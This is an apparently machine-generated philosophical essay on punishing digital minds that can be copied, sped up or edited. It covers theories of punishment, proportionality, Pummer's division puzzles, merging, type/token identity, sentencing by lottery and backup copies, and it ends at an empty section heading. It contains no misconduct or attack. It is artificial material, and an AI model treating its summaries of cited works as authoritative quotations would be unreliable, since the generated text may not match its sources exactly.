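# Punishing and rehabilitating minds that can be copied, edited or run at different speeds

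## The reasons for punishing, and what copying, speed and editing change

The punishment of digital minds is a small topic in moral and legal philosophy. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It could be an upload, made by scanning a human brain and emulating it in software, or an AI built from scratch. Nobody has yet uploaded a human being, and philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI has a mind in the sense that matters for punishment, so most of the literature consists of thought experiments. These bear on criminal law because it is built on the assumption, usually unstated, that an offender is one person, lives at about the same pace as his judge and victim, and cannot have his mind directly edited. Each part of this assumption could be false of a digital mind, and it would then be unclear which punishments the ordinary reasons for punishing would support.

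### Why states punish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) defines legal punishment as a burden that an authority deliberately imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, and that also expresses condemnation. In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, Andrew von Hirsch points out that a tax and a fine both take a person's money, but only the fine expresses disapproval.

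The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the question of what justifies punishment combines several questions: why have such a system at all, whom it may punish, how much, and by what means. Someone could consistently answer the first by pointing to lower crime and the second by pointing to guilt.

Imprisoning a burglar can reduce crime in several ways. The prospect of prison may deter other people from burglary, and the memory of it may deter him from doing it again. Prison also incapacitates him, because he cannot burgle anyone while he is there. And it may rehabilitate him, if something like learning a trade or being treated for an addiction leaves him with no wish or need to steal. Consequentialists, who judge a practice by its results, think that only benefits like these could justify punishment. On their view, the benefits must outweigh the prisoner's suffering, the cost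 to the public and the harm to his family, and there must be no gentler method that works as well.

Critics answer that the consequentialist view makes justice depend on luck. It might justify jailing an innocent man, for example, if that would calm a crime wave. Consequentialists usually reply that such cases almost never arise in the real world, and that officials who thought they had found one would mostly be wrong. This reply depends on facts about the world, many of which digital minds would change.

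Deterrence and rehabilitation also face objections on behalf of the guilty. Hegel wrote that deterrence treats a man like a dog, because it threatens him instead of giving him moral reasons. Critics of rehabilitation similarly argue that a state that sets out to reform offenders by whatever humane technique works is treating them, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase, as "objects to be re-formed". This is probably unfair to rehabilitation as prisons practise it, since a prisoner can ignore a course on anger management, but the objection is more serious where the technique cannot fail.

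Retributivists justify punishment by desert, meaning what a wrongdoer ought to suffer simply because of the wrong. They hold that the state has reason to punish a guilty person in proportion to the crime even if no further good comes of it, and that nothing entitles it to punish the innocent or to punish the guilty more than they deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) gives the example of a judge who has to sentence a rapist who has since fallen ill and can no longer hurt anyone. She could secretly send him to enjoy himself on a tropical island, on condition that he occasionally appears on video in prison clothes, so that the public believes he is suffering and potential offenders are still deterred. If nobody ever found out, this would achieve everything a consequentialist wants from punishment, yet many people feel that the judge would be doing something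 unjust.

Opponents of retributivism distrust that feeling. Some suspect it is a disguised desire for revenge, and T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, finds it morally repugnant to hold that anyone's suffering is good in itself. Others doubt that people have the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment. This doubt applies equally to humans and digital minds, so it is no reason to sentence them differently.

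A weaker version, negative retributivism, treats desert only as an upper limit. The reason to punish is to prevent crime, but the state may not punish the innocent, or punish the guilty more than they deserve. Hart held roughly this view, which is attractive because it rules out jailing an innocent man without requiring anyone to value suffering. The encyclopedia raises an objection. If a robber deserves anything up to five years, there seems to be some reason to give him five years, which the negative retributivist denies. The negative retributivist could drop talk of desert and say that the robber has forfeited his right against punishment, but then it is hard to explain why he has forfeited five years' worth of the right and not fifty.

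Von Hirsch belongs to a different tradition, in which the point of punishment is censure. Blaming the offender recognises the victim's rights and treats the offender as a moral agent, who can feel remorse, resolve to do better, or argue that the act was not wrong. A sanction without blame, however effective, would treat people as dangerous animals to restrain or condition. A public statement could express the blame without prison, but von Hirsch defends hard treatment because most of us can hear a moral appeal and still be tempted, and the prospect of hardship adds a prudential reason to the moral one. R. A. Duff, another censure theorist, gives hardship a larger role, as a kind of secular penance that helps the offender understand the wrong and make amends for it. His critics say that a liberal state should not reach that far into anyone's conscience.

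### How much punishment

Proportionality requires the severity of a punishment to match the seriousness of the crime. It has two parts, which work very differently.

Ordinal proportionality requires that equally serious crimes get equally severe punishments and that worse crimes get worse ones. On the censure view, severity expresses how strongly the community condemns an act, so giving one of two equally guilty robbers an extra year because he seems likelier to reoffend blames him more for the same crime. Cardinal proportionality concerns the punishment scale as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* shows why ranking alone is not enough. A state that fined murderers $100 and everyone else less could rank its crimes perfectly, and so could a state that imprisoned litterers for forty years and everyone else for longer.

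Nobody has a convincing way to determine the right absolute sentence for a crime. Von Hirsch argues that armed robbery clearly deserves substantial punishment, but that we can't work out by thinking harder whether that means two years or three. He concludes that the severity of the penalty scale is partly a convention. A legal system fixes some anchor points, and the ranking of crimes by seriousness then tightly constrains the other penalties. But he argues for keeping the whole scale moderate, because as penalties rise, the law's moral appeal matters less relative to its threat. Berman (2020) notes that theorists disagree about whether proportionality forbids sentences that are too light as well as those that are too heavy.

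Severity has at least two dimensions, harshness and duration. Von Hirsch would measure it by how a penalty typically affects an offender's quality of life, not by how much a particular prisoner minds it. This method assumes a typical offender, which is workable for humans because a year in prison takes up roughly the same share of most lives.

### What a computer makes possible

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2011) describes an upload who wants as large a clan as possible. It copies itself, each copy is mature from its first moment and has the same wish, and the population doubles every few minutes or hours until the money for hardware runs out. The paper discusses the effect on the welfare system, but copying also complicates punishment. If the upload had embezzled that money the day before, the police would face thousands of minds who all remember doing it.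 The law assumes that one person's crime leaves one person to answer for it, and even with only two such minds, whether both are guilty is a hard question.

A digital mind's speed depends on its hardware. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that humanlike digital minds could probably think at least thousands of times faster than we do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an upload running at a thousand times human speed who watches someone drop a coffee mug. While the mug falls, the upload finishes the morning paper and sends a few emails. One second of wall-clock time, the time that everyone else's clocks show, is about 17 minutes of subjective time for the upload. The upload really does have a thousand times as much experience per second, unlike a person on a stimulant, whose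 thoughts can seem to race while the brain computes at much its usual rate. A one-year sentence would therefore contain different amounts of experience for prisoners running at different speeds, and a court would have to decide whether to measure it in subjective or wall-clock time.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect that electronic interventions could directly reprogram a digital mind's goals and reward systems. If an upload shoplifted compulsively, a technician might find the urge and delete it in an afternoon, leaving the upload's memories, friendships and job skills as they were. Human justice has never had that option. It can threaten an offender, lock him up, argue with him or teach him, but any change depends on how he responds. Many arguments for and against rehabilitation assume that the offender can resist it.

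Copying mainly complicates Hart's question of whom to punish, and speed mainly complicates his question of how much. Editing affects the choice of how to punish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have discussed that choice too little even for human offenders.

### The same person, or someone exactly like them

Once copies exist, "Did this person do it?" stops being a simple question. Philosophers use some terms here that are worth having straight.

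Numerical identity means being one and the same individual. Two newly minted coins can be exactly alike without being numerically identical. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the difference by imagining a machine that scans him and builds a perfect Replica elsewhere, while he goes on living with a damaged heart. The Replica has all his memories and his character, but they are two people. Parfit writes, "When I pinch myself, he feels nothing," and the Replica will live for another forty years after Parfit dies.

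Many philosophers explain in psychological terms what makes a woman of eighty the same person as a girl of ten. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering what the girl did, carrying out what she intended, or still having some of her traits. It comes in degrees, and over seventy years it may fade almost to nothing. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The woman may remember nothing of being ten, but she remembers being fifty quite well, at fifty she remembered being twenty-five, and so on back. Continuity can therefore hold between the woman and the girl even if they have no direct link.

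In ordinary lives, identity and psychological continuity go together, but copying can separate them. Parfit (1976) stresses in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters* that identity is one-to-one and all-or-nothing, while psychological relations can hold between one person and several and can be stronger or weaker. A minute after copying, a mind and its copy are far more alike than most people are to themselves thirty years ago. Parfit's account of identity also requires uniqueness, so a person who becomes two equally good successors is identical with neither. He thought this mattered less than it seems to. In his view, we have reason to care about continuity and connectedness, and being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

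Not everyone accepts this, and someone who does could still doubt what follows for punishment. In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) presents Parfit's claim as one about prudence, meaning whose future I should care for as I care for my own, from which Parfit then drew large conclusions for moral theory. Applying the claim to desert requires that further step. Parfit took it in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), arguing that weak connections between a present self and the earlier one who committed a crime can reduce what the present self deserves. A court that agreed would have to treat guilt as something that can fade. If it relied on identity instead, it would have a yes-or-no answer for every human defendant but would still have to decide how to treat copies. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a further instance of the original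 person.

### Equal status and unequal treatment

It would be convenient if digital offenders simply mattered less. The main argument that they do not is about moral status, which a being has if it counts for its own sake, so that we can wrong it and not just damage it. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, proposed that it is morally irrelevant whether somebody runs on silicon or on biological tissue, so long as the difference does not affect how they function or what they experience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later split the idea into a pair of principles, and Bostrom and Shulman take both over:

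- Substrate non-discrimination: two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience, who differ only in what they are made of, have the same moral status.
- Ontogeny non-discrimination: two such beings who differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status.

The argument for the substrate principle is that the difference between silicon and carbon, like a difference in skin colour, has no moral weight of its own. For the ontogeny principle, Bostrom and Yudkowsky appeal to what most people already believe about children, whose moral status does not depend on whether their parents used gamete selection. Schwitzgebel and Garza's *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. Neither principle implies that a computer can be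 conscious, only what moral status it would have if it were.

Bostrom and Shulman put the principles forward tentatively and list possible exceptions. If a being's relationships can raise its status, as Mary Anne Warren holds about pets and human babies, then two beings alike on the inside could differ in status. Bostrom and Shulman also say that equal status does not require identical treatment. A hospital with one dose of a life-saving drug might give it to the younger of two patients because she has more to gain, without thinking the older one matters less. A state might need different rules on reproduction for beings who can copy themselves in seconds, and it might limit the political power of copies that came from illegal mass replication, to discourage the practice. The choice between patients rests on what each of them stands to gain, whereas the limit on political power protects everyone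 else at the expense of copies who did not choose to be made.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also warn that many everyday moral rules are rules of thumb that depend on certain facts about humans, and that it is easy to mistake them for basic principles. "Same crime, same sentence" may be one such rule. A judge who gives a human and an upload identically worded sentences may be treating them as equals or treating one far worse, and she can't tell which from their equal status alone. So for each kind of digital offender, we need to ask when equal respect requires a different sentence.

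Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, from sapience, which includes self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons. Punishment in the full sense seems to need both, since a mind must be able to feel in order to suffer what it deserves and to weigh reasons in order to make use of censure. Whether any AI running today has either is a separate dispute. In 2023 Bostrom and Shulman said only that it was not obvious whether present or near-term systems were conscious to some degree. The cases that follow, apart from the one about AI agents already in use, concern minds that are conscious and responsible for what they do.

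## An offender who divides into two after the crime

Suppose a digital mind commits a murder and somebody copies it a week later. Two minds now remember the killing, and a court has to decide whether to punish one, both or neither. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using cases about human brains. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) imagines a man who murders an old lady because she cut in front of him at the grocery store. Over the next week the killer realises how wrong this was and reforms completely. Pummer stipulates that punishing him would deter nobody and do no other good. The killer does not need rehabilitation either, so the only remaining reason to punish him is that he deserves it.

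Then a drunk driver hits the killer as he cycles home from the soup kitchen where he has begun to volunteer. The crash destroys most of his body and separates the two halves of his brain. Surgeons transplant each half into a cloned body, and either half is enough to carry on his whole mental life. Pummer names the resulting people Lefty and Righty. The hospital sends them, still unconscious, to the killer's two cottages, a hundred miles apart. Each wakes the next morning remembering the murder and the swerving car, but nothing after that.

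Pummer assumes that the killer would have survived as Lefty if only the left half had survived, and as Righty if only the right half had. Each man is therefore a continuer of the killer, meaning that he would have been the same person as the killer if the other man had not existed. But the killer can't be both of them, because they are two people. If facts about brains and psychology determine who is who, nothing favours one man over the other, so the killer is neither, as on Parfit's account. People who believe in souls can say that one man has the killer's soul, though no court could find out which.

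Nearly all psychological theories of personal identity allow this kind of division, and so do many physical ones, since each man has half of the killer's brain. Copying a digital mind fits the psychological theories better, because a new instance on another computer may contain no physical part of the old one. Someone who thinks a person is a particular physical object would deny that the new instance was ever the killer, and might punish only the instance on the original hardware. But they would also have to say that an upload is innocent of everything its human original did, even if the original uploaded himself to avoid arrest.

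### Three claims that cannot all be true

Pummer's puzzle comes from three claims, each of which seems hard to deny:

- Desert: someone who culpably does something very wrong ought to suffer for it, other things being equal, simply because he did it. This holds even if he has repented and his suffering would benefit nobody.
- Irrelevance of Others: the mere existence of another person cannot change how much punishment someone deserves.
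- Irrelevance of Division: the total amount of deserved punishment cannot go up merely because somebody divides.

Say that the killer deserves twenty years. Pummer's Multiplication Argument then goes as follows:

1. If there had been no accident, the killer would deserve twenty years. This follows from Desert.
2. If that is right, Lefty would also deserve twenty years if he were the only survivor, because he would be the killer.
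3. So Lefty, as the only survivor, would deserve twenty years.
4. By Irrelevance of Others, Righty's survival makes no difference to this, so Lefty still deserves twenty years when both survive.
5. If the killer would deserve twenty years without the accident, Righty would also deserve twenty if he were the only survivor.
6. So Righty, as the only survivor, would deserve twenty years.
7. By Irrelevance of Others, Lefty's survival makes no difference to this, so Righty still deserves twenty years when both survive.
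8. So when both survive, both deserve twenty years.
9. If both deserve twenty years, the total has gone from twenty to forty merely because the killer divided.
10. So division alone can increase the total.

This contradicts Irrelevance of Division, so at least one of the three claims must be false. The table shows four ways of sentencing Lefty and Righty, and what each would mean after ten rounds of division, when the killer would have 1,024 continuers.

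| Sentence | Lefty and Righty | 1,024 continuers | Total served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is guilty | Both go free | All go free | None |
| Equal shares | 10 years each | About a week each | 20 years in both cases |
| Full sentence for everyone | 20 years each | 20 years each | 40 years, or 20,480 years |
| Lottery | One serves 20 years | One serves 20 years | 20 years in both cases |

### Neither man is the killer

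Lefty's lawyer could argue that the killer is neither Lefty nor Righty, and that nobody can deserve punishment for what someone else did. Pummer attributes this last principle to John Locke. Accepting it would mean rejecting Irrelevance of Others, because Lefty would then be guilty only if Righty had died.

Pummer thinks the principle that people cannot deserve punishment for someone else's crime is plausible only in cases where nobody divides. On this view, Lefty can deserve punishment for the killer's crime because he is the killer's continuer. All that stops him from being the killer is "a technicality involving the logic of identity", namely that one man cannot be identical to two. If the surgeon had dropped and ruined the right half of the brain, Lefty would be a murderer facing twenty years. It is hard to believe that he is innocent just because that half survived.

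If the law accepted the lawyer's argument, it would also lose its power to deter. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) imagines a society where people often choose to divide and don't mind ceasing to exist as long as they have successors. A criminal there could escape punishment by dividing, so threatening to punish only the person who did the deed would achieve very little. A digital mind might be able to escape in the same way within seconds.

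*Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) offers another reason to doubt that responsibility requires identity. It argues that even if we are not the same agent over time, we can still be complicit in past acts, open to criticism for them or liable for them, much as one person can share responsibility for what another did. This makes it easier to see how Lefty could be answerable for the murder, but a retributivist also needs to show that he deserves to suffer for it. An heir may have to pay a dead man's debts out of the estate without deserving to suffer for them. The case for sending Lefty to prison therefore depends on how much closer he is to the killer than an heir is to the dead man. He is very close, since he has the killer's memories and character and half of the killer's brain.

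The lawyer could argue instead that the killer has already been punished, because the crash ended his existence, which is as bad as the death penalty. Pummer replies with Parfit's view that identity is not what we have reason to care about. If the killer had known that his brain was about to split, he could have taken a pill to liquefy the right half and survived as Lefty. Pummer thinks he would have had no self-interested reason to take it. Having two continuers is at least as good for him as ordinary survival, so dividing can't count as a punishment.

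Parfit also considered a more radical argument, that no criminal deserves punishment, whether or not they divide. Its premises are that desert requires a deep fact of identity beyond the physical and psychological facts, and that no such fact exists. Pummer knows of nobody, including Parfit, who stopped believing in desert because of this argument. He suspects that people who believe in desert but reject the deep fact deny that desert requires such a fact.

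### Ten years each

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers a murderer who divides after being sentenced to twenty years in prison, and asks whether each resulting person should serve twenty years or only ten. Ten years each is appealing because it treats the two men equally and keeps the total prison time for the murder at twenty years.

Pummer objects that it makes Lefty's desert depend on luck. Lefty gets a ten-year reduction only because a second set of surgeons, working on someone else, did their job well. Luck can affect how much punishment a person suffers, but Pummer denies that it can affect how much punishment the person deserves. He points out that Satan would not deserve any less if he escaped into an impregnable bunker.

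Irrelevance of Others concerns the mere existence of other people, so what Lefty deserves can still depend on the killer, without whom he would deserve nothing. Lefty deserves punishment because the killer murdered someone and Lefty is the killer's continuer. He is not Righty's continuer, so Righty does not affect what he deserves in the same way. If Righty later robbed a bank by himself, nobody would add the robbery to Lefty's sentence, and it would be odd if Righty's existence could still shorten it.

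A murderer who never divided would serve twenty years, so on von Hirsch's censure view, giving Lefty ten condemns the same murder half as much. Sharing the sentence is also easy to exploit, because a digital mind that made 1,024 continuers would leave each of them with about a week in prison. A court could treat deliberate copying as an attempt to evade justice and punish it separately, but this wouldn't help with accidental copies or copies that somebody else made.

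Money may be different. Pummer suggests that if the killer had owed a debt, it might be reasonable for Lefty and Righty to owe half each. A debt can shrink through luck, for instance when the creditor forgives it or a stranger takes it over, so it isn't strange that having a fellow debtor could shrink it too. If so, a court could divide the compensation that Lefty and Righty owe the victim's family without dividing their prison sentences.

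### Twenty years each

The remaining answer is that Lefty and Righty each deserve the full twenty years, which means denying Irrelevance of Division. Pummer admits that some people will see nothing wrong with this, since there are two men, both remember committing the murder, and neither serves longer than the killer would have.

They might be troubled that the total goes up without anyone having done anything worse. Pummer has the killer repent before the crash so that dividing him produces two decent people. If he had been unrepentant, and both men had woken up pleased about the murder, one could say that the world now contained more vice and therefore more desert. In Pummer's case, there is one murder, one set of bad motives and forty years of deserved punishment.

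Pummer then imagines that drunk drivers hit both Lefty and Righty, splitting each brain in two, and that a machine regrows each half into a whole brain. There are now four people, and repeating the process makes eight, then 1,024 after ten rounds in all. If each of them deserves twenty years, a single murder has led to 20,480 years of deserved prison, and the total could rise without limit. The machine is science fiction, but ten rounds of copying a digital mind might take only an afternoon.

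Someone who believes in Desert could accept this. The idea that more punishment requires more fault comes from a world where nobody divides, so it may be as unreliable here as the idea that only the killer himself can be guilty. The total is also somewhat misleading, since nobody serves 20,480 years. But Desert does imply that there is a reason to impose every one of those years on people who have all reformed. A negative retributivist, who treats desert only as an upper limit, avoids this implication. On this view, the state may punish each of the 1,024 for up to twenty years if that would prevent enough crime. Pummer stipulates that it would prevent none, so they can all go free. The negative retributivist still has to accept that copying a murderer increases the amount of punishment the state is allowed to inflict.

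### Copies that merge again

Pummer sees a more serious problem with giving everyone the full sentence, which appears when people merge. He imagines Angela and Barbara, who are made of liquid metal and grow up in separate but identical surroundings. After 48 years they are still exactly alike, and they flow together into one person, Carol. Pummer argues that Carol is to each of them what a future self would ordinarily be, so punishing Carol amounts to punishing both. If Angela and Barbara had each deserved twenty years, Carol would deserve twenty rather than forty, because giving her forty would be like giving each of them forty.

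Now suppose that both women commit murder shortly before merging. Angela planned hers and deserves twenty years. Barbara acted on impulse and deserves fifteen. A machine then gives Barbara false memories of having planned her murder, so that the two minds match and can merge smoothly. Pummer holds that these memories don't make Barbara any guiltier, because they came from the machine, not from anything she did. A technician might be able to write a digital mind's memories, so remembering a murder wouldn't prove that the mind had committed it.

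To work out what Carol deserves, Pummer considers two ordinary prisoners who deserve twenty and fifteen years but have to receive the same sentence. The average, 17.5 years, seems reasonable, or a little less if punishing people too much is worse than punishing them too little. If a million prisoners deserved twenty years and only one deserved fifteen, the shared sentence should surely be higher. Punishing a merged person amounts to punishing everyone who merged, so the number of people who deserve each sentence should matter in the same way when people merge.

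But suppose Angela first divides into a million people, who all merge with Barbara a few seconds later to form a woman Pummer calls Dorothy. If each of the million deserves twenty years, Dorothy should get nearly twenty, whereas Carol gets about 17.5. Yet the only difference is that Angela spent a few seconds as a million people. If the million had merged back into one person before Barbara joined them, that person would have deserved twenty years, as Angela did, and merging her with Barbara would have been no different from the original case. It seems absurd that Dorothy should get a longer sentence because Barbara joined slightly earlier.

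Either Dorothy deserves more than Carol, or the number of people who merge doesn't matter, or the people who result from a division don't each deserve the full sentence. Pummer considers an exception for people who are about to merge, so that Angela's million continuers would each deserve less than twenty years. He rejects it because what they deserve now would then depend on what happens to them later. Under this exception, a court that could fit the equivalent of twenty years of punishment into the few seconds before a merger would have to know whether the continuers planned to merge before it could sentence them.

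Pummer concludes that believers in Desert have some reason to rethink it. He thinks it may be right to abandon it, though he isn't sure, and he denies that anyone can keep it without drawbacks. Declaring that Desert doesn't apply to people who divide would not help, because Lefty would then deserve punishment if he alone survived but not if Righty survived too, which again makes his guilt depend on Righty. Pummer's target is only the claim that wrongdoers ought to suffer even when it benefits nobody. Someone could reject that claim and still hold some other view about what people deserve.

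### Punishment for a particular act

In *There's No Need to Rethink Desert*, Curtis replies that Pummer's principle leaves out the act being punished. A claim about desert involves a person, a punishment and an act that the punishment is for. If Suzy commits a murder and a robbery, she may deserve twenty years for the murder and another six for the robbery, and a judge would need to keep the two apart.

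Once we do the same for Dorothy, the problem with merging disappears. She answers for two acts, the murders that Angela and Barbara committed. Carol also answers for two, so they deserve the same sentence. If a million separate murderers had merged with Barbara, the resulting person would answer for a million and one murders, and it would be plausible to punish her more harshly. On Curtis's account, then, merging more people raises the resulting person's sentence only if they bring more crimes with them.

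Curtis admits that this has a counterintuitive consequence. Just before merging, a million continuers of Angela look no different from a million separate murderers. Each group contains a million people who deserve twenty years each, and one might think that only the present situation should matter. Curtis replies that this intuition comes from living in a world without division, where someone who deserves punishment is always the one who committed the crime, so we never need to ask how many crimes made a group of people guilty. The intuition also implies that Dorothy should get more than Carol, because a moment before merging there were a million and one people in Dorothy's case and two in Carol's. Pummer himself thinks that she shouldn't.

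This is a good answer to the problem about merging, but it doesn't reduce the 20,480 years. Curtis accepts that every continuer deserves the full sentence for the original act. He also accepts that if Angela's million continuers had not merged, and a court had to give them and Barbara one common sentence, their number should make it longer, even though there were only two murders. So if Lefty and Righty are still separate people, on his view they deserve twenty years each. To avoid that, Curtis would have to add that one act can justify only one sentence, however many people are answerable for it, which leads back to either giving them ten years each or choosing one of them to punish.

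### Whether both men could be the killer

On the view discussed so far, the killer is neither Lefty nor Righty. The American philosopher David Lewis disagreed. He thought there were two people all along, who shared a body and a brain until the crash separated them, much as two bus routes can share a road before they part. On this view, Lefty and Righty both went to the grocery store and both killed the old lady.

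Noonan defends this view because it preserves the ordinary belief that only the person who did a deed deserves punishment for it. On this view, Lefty and Righty are both guilty, and neither can escape punishment by dividing, since nobody ceases to exist when the brain splits. Noonan also explains why the killer never noticed that he was two people. Before the crash, neither could single himself out by thinking "I", because they shared a brain and the thought belonged equally to both, so the most they could knowingly think was "we".

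Pummer says that his puzzles also arise on Lewis's view, in a slightly different form. On that view, two murderers would have deserved twenty years each from the start, so the total deserved would not rise from twenty to forty years at the crash. Before the crash, a single cell could have held them both, and twenty years in it would have fully punished each of them. After the crash, they would need two cells. This makes the doubling less mysterious, but it also means that the number of murderers in the grocery store depended on what a drunk driver did a week later. If the accidents had continued until there were 1,024 people, there would have been 1,024 murderers in the store.

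Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, agrees with Lewis that someone can survive division, but rejects Lewis's view that two people shared a body beforehand. Many philosophers, perhaps most, rule out branching, as Parfit does by requiring uniqueness. Walker argues that any theory that excludes branching has serious problems, especially for criminal punishment. He is thinking of uploads and molecule-for-molecule copies of people, and thinks both might be possible this century.

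His alternative uses the distinction between types and tokens. The word "noon" contains two tokens of one type, the letter "o". Walker had already applied the distinction to digital minds in *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011), where he argued that uploading preserves type identity but not token identity. On this approach, Lefty and Righty are different tokens of the same person, so Lefty can't excuse himself by saying that somebody else committed the crime.

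In an online discussion of Walker's earlier paper, *Personal identity and uploading*, one commenter doubts that a person could be a type, since types are abstract entities and it would be quite a surprise to learn that you are one. The commenter adds that we normally tell people apart by their bodies, and never count two bodies as one person because their minds are similar. The objection seems to be a particular problem for punishment, since a court can lock up a token but not an abstract entity.

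It is also unclear how long Lefty and Righty would remain the same type. According to an essay from Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, personal identity is a type, but identical tokens come to represent different types once their states diverge. Lefty and Righty diverge as soon as they wake up in different cottages. If the type is that specific, neither of them is the killer from then on. But then nobody else would be the person he was yesterday either, so a defender of the theory needs a broader type, one that a person still belongs to after his memories change and perhaps even after he reforms morally.

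*Punish no clone* (2023), a commentary on Walker's article, raises difficulties for using types to explain how artworks or persons last over time, and proposes an alternative that draws on Parfit. Mertsalov (2023), in *In defence of the standard psychological theory*, argues that the type/token approach is untenable and that the usual psychological theory can already handle branching. Pummer's treatment of Lefty suggests that such a theory could do so by holding that Lefty is not the killer but deserves punishment anyway because he is the killer's continuer.

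Even if Walker is right, a judge would still not know how long to imprison each man. The twenty-year sentence might apply to the type, in which case one token could serve it for both. Or it might apply to each token, making the total forty years again.

### Punishing one of them by lottery

If Lefty and Righty are equally guilty and forty years seems too much for one murder, the court could toss a coin and have only the loser serve twenty years. Both would have the same chance of going free, and the total would stay at twenty years however many continuers there were.

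A coin toss does not give both men what they deserve. If each deserves twenty years, the winner escapes the punishment he deserves, and if each deserves ten, the loser serves twice what he deserves, which even a negative retributivist forbids. A coin toss is at most a fair way to decide whom to punish when there is a good reason not to punish everyone who deserves it, such as the cost of running 1,024 prison cells or a wish to limit suffering.

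Criminal law already lets luck influence sentences. A gunman who shoots at someone and misses usually gets a lighter sentence than one who hits, even if only a gust of wind made the difference. David Lewis argued in a 1989 paper on penal lotteries that this practice is a disguised lottery, since everyone who makes the same attempt runs the same risk of the heavier punishment. But the gunman who misses has not killed anyone, whereas Lefty and Righty are both answerable for a completed murder, so the comparison supports leaving punishment to chance more than it supports letting one of them off entirely.

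It may also matter when the court tosses the coin. Noonan discusses a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross in which a man named Clive has to choose between two operations. The first leaves one person, who suffers ten years of torture. The second divides Clive into two people, and a coin toss decides which of them suffers for ten years and which for nine. Ross argues that on Lewis's view Clive should expect 9.5 years from the second operation and so has a selfish reason to choose it, which seems wrong because it only adds another victim. Noonan replies that if Clive is going to divide, there is no single Clive to have that expectation. There are two people who know that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, and neither can yet ask which one he will be.

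If Noonan is right, a judge who tossed the coin before the division could not tell the offender that he had an even chance of going free, because "he" would not refer to a single person. After the division, Lefty and Righty could each think about his own prospects, and each would face a one-in-two risk of punishment. A court that wants to defend the lottery as fair to both should therefore toss the coin after the division.

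The lottery's effect on deterrence depends on how offenders think about their continuers. If a digital mind made 1,024 of them, each would have less than a 0.1% chance of prison. That is not much of a threat to a mind that will care only about itself once it has divided, but a mind that cared equally about all its continuers would know that one of them was certain to serve twenty years.

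## Copies made before the crime

Lefty and Righty both remember the murder because the killer divided after committing it. A digital mind could also have copies made before its crime, which would remember nothing of it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines two conscious robots with humanlike minds, Shriya and Alaleh, who pay for an expensive backup every year. Shriya makes hers in March. That summer she dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya, called Shriya-2, arrives in a new body, started from the backup. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August. Alaleh has to tell her what she missed, and Shriya-2 has to retake her knitting course.

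Now suppose that Shriya robbed a bank in July. Should Shriya-2 go to prison for it?

### Shriya-2's defence

Schwitzgebel suggests that Shriya-2 might defend herself by comparing her case to that of a duplicate started straight after the March backup. If that duplicate had lived her own life from then on, she would bear no responsibility for the bank robbery the other Shriya committed in July. Shriya-2 differs only in that her backup was stored for a few months before anyone started it. Time in storage can't make her guilty, so she is innocent too.

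Pummer's account of division supports her. Neither Lefty nor Righty is responsible for what the other does after the crash, and Shriya-2 and the Shriya who robbed the bank are related in the same way. Both are continuers of the Shriya who existed in March, and they are connected only through her. If that connection were enough to make Shriya-2 guilty of the robbery, Righty would be responsible for everything Lefty did after the crash.

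A prosecutor could reply that the delay matters because there was never more than one Shriya at a time. On a view like Parfit's, which requires uniqueness, two robots who exist together cannot both be Shriya. If one follows the other, perhaps Shriya has simply survived and lost a few months of memory, and a concussion that did the same to a bank robber would not excuse him. But if the technician had started the backup an hour before the parachute failed, instead of a week after, the prosecutor's view would make Shriya-2 innocent because of that hour of overlap. Her guilt would then depend on whether another person existed, which Irrelevance of Others rules out. The concussion is also a poor comparison, because a concussed robber still has the brain that robbed the bank and any changes the robbery made to his habits and scruples. Nothing that happened in July left any trace in Shriya-2.

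Walker's theory, on which a person is a type with many tokens, gives the prosecutor another option. If the robber and Shriya-2, the March duplicate, are tokens of the same person, Shriya-2 can't defend herself by saying that somebody else did it. But the court would then have to convict a robot who spent the whole summer in another city and knew nothing about the bank. Walker could avoid this by saying that the two became different people at some point after March, but then Shriya-2 would have her defence back.

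It may also seem unfair that Shriya-2 gets everything good about being Shriya, including her possessions, and nothing bad. Schwitzgebel asks whether she should accept a Nobel prize for work Shriya did after the backup, and whether she should keep a promise Shriya made in July to give lectures in China. He thinks perhaps she should keep it if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if it dates from her childhood. Shriya-2 could be consistent by refusing both the prize and the prison sentence. She can still claim the house, because Shriya already owned it in March, and for the same reason she has to answer for any crime Shriya had committed by then. But it would be hard for her to justify keeping the money from the bank.

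Schwitzgebel's remark about promises suggests that guilt, too, might depend on the age of the backup. That would be a useful compromise, since it is uncomfortable to acquit a copy made five minutes before the crime. But a copy's resemblance to the robber cannot be the reason to convict her. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from a later paper, Schwitzgebel imagines duplicates who split twenty years ago and have lived virtually identical lives since. He suggests that having lived independently may matter in itself, even if the two remain alike. If one of them robbed a bank, the likeness would be a reason to watch the other, but courts should not treat it as proof of guilt.

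### Backups as a means of escape

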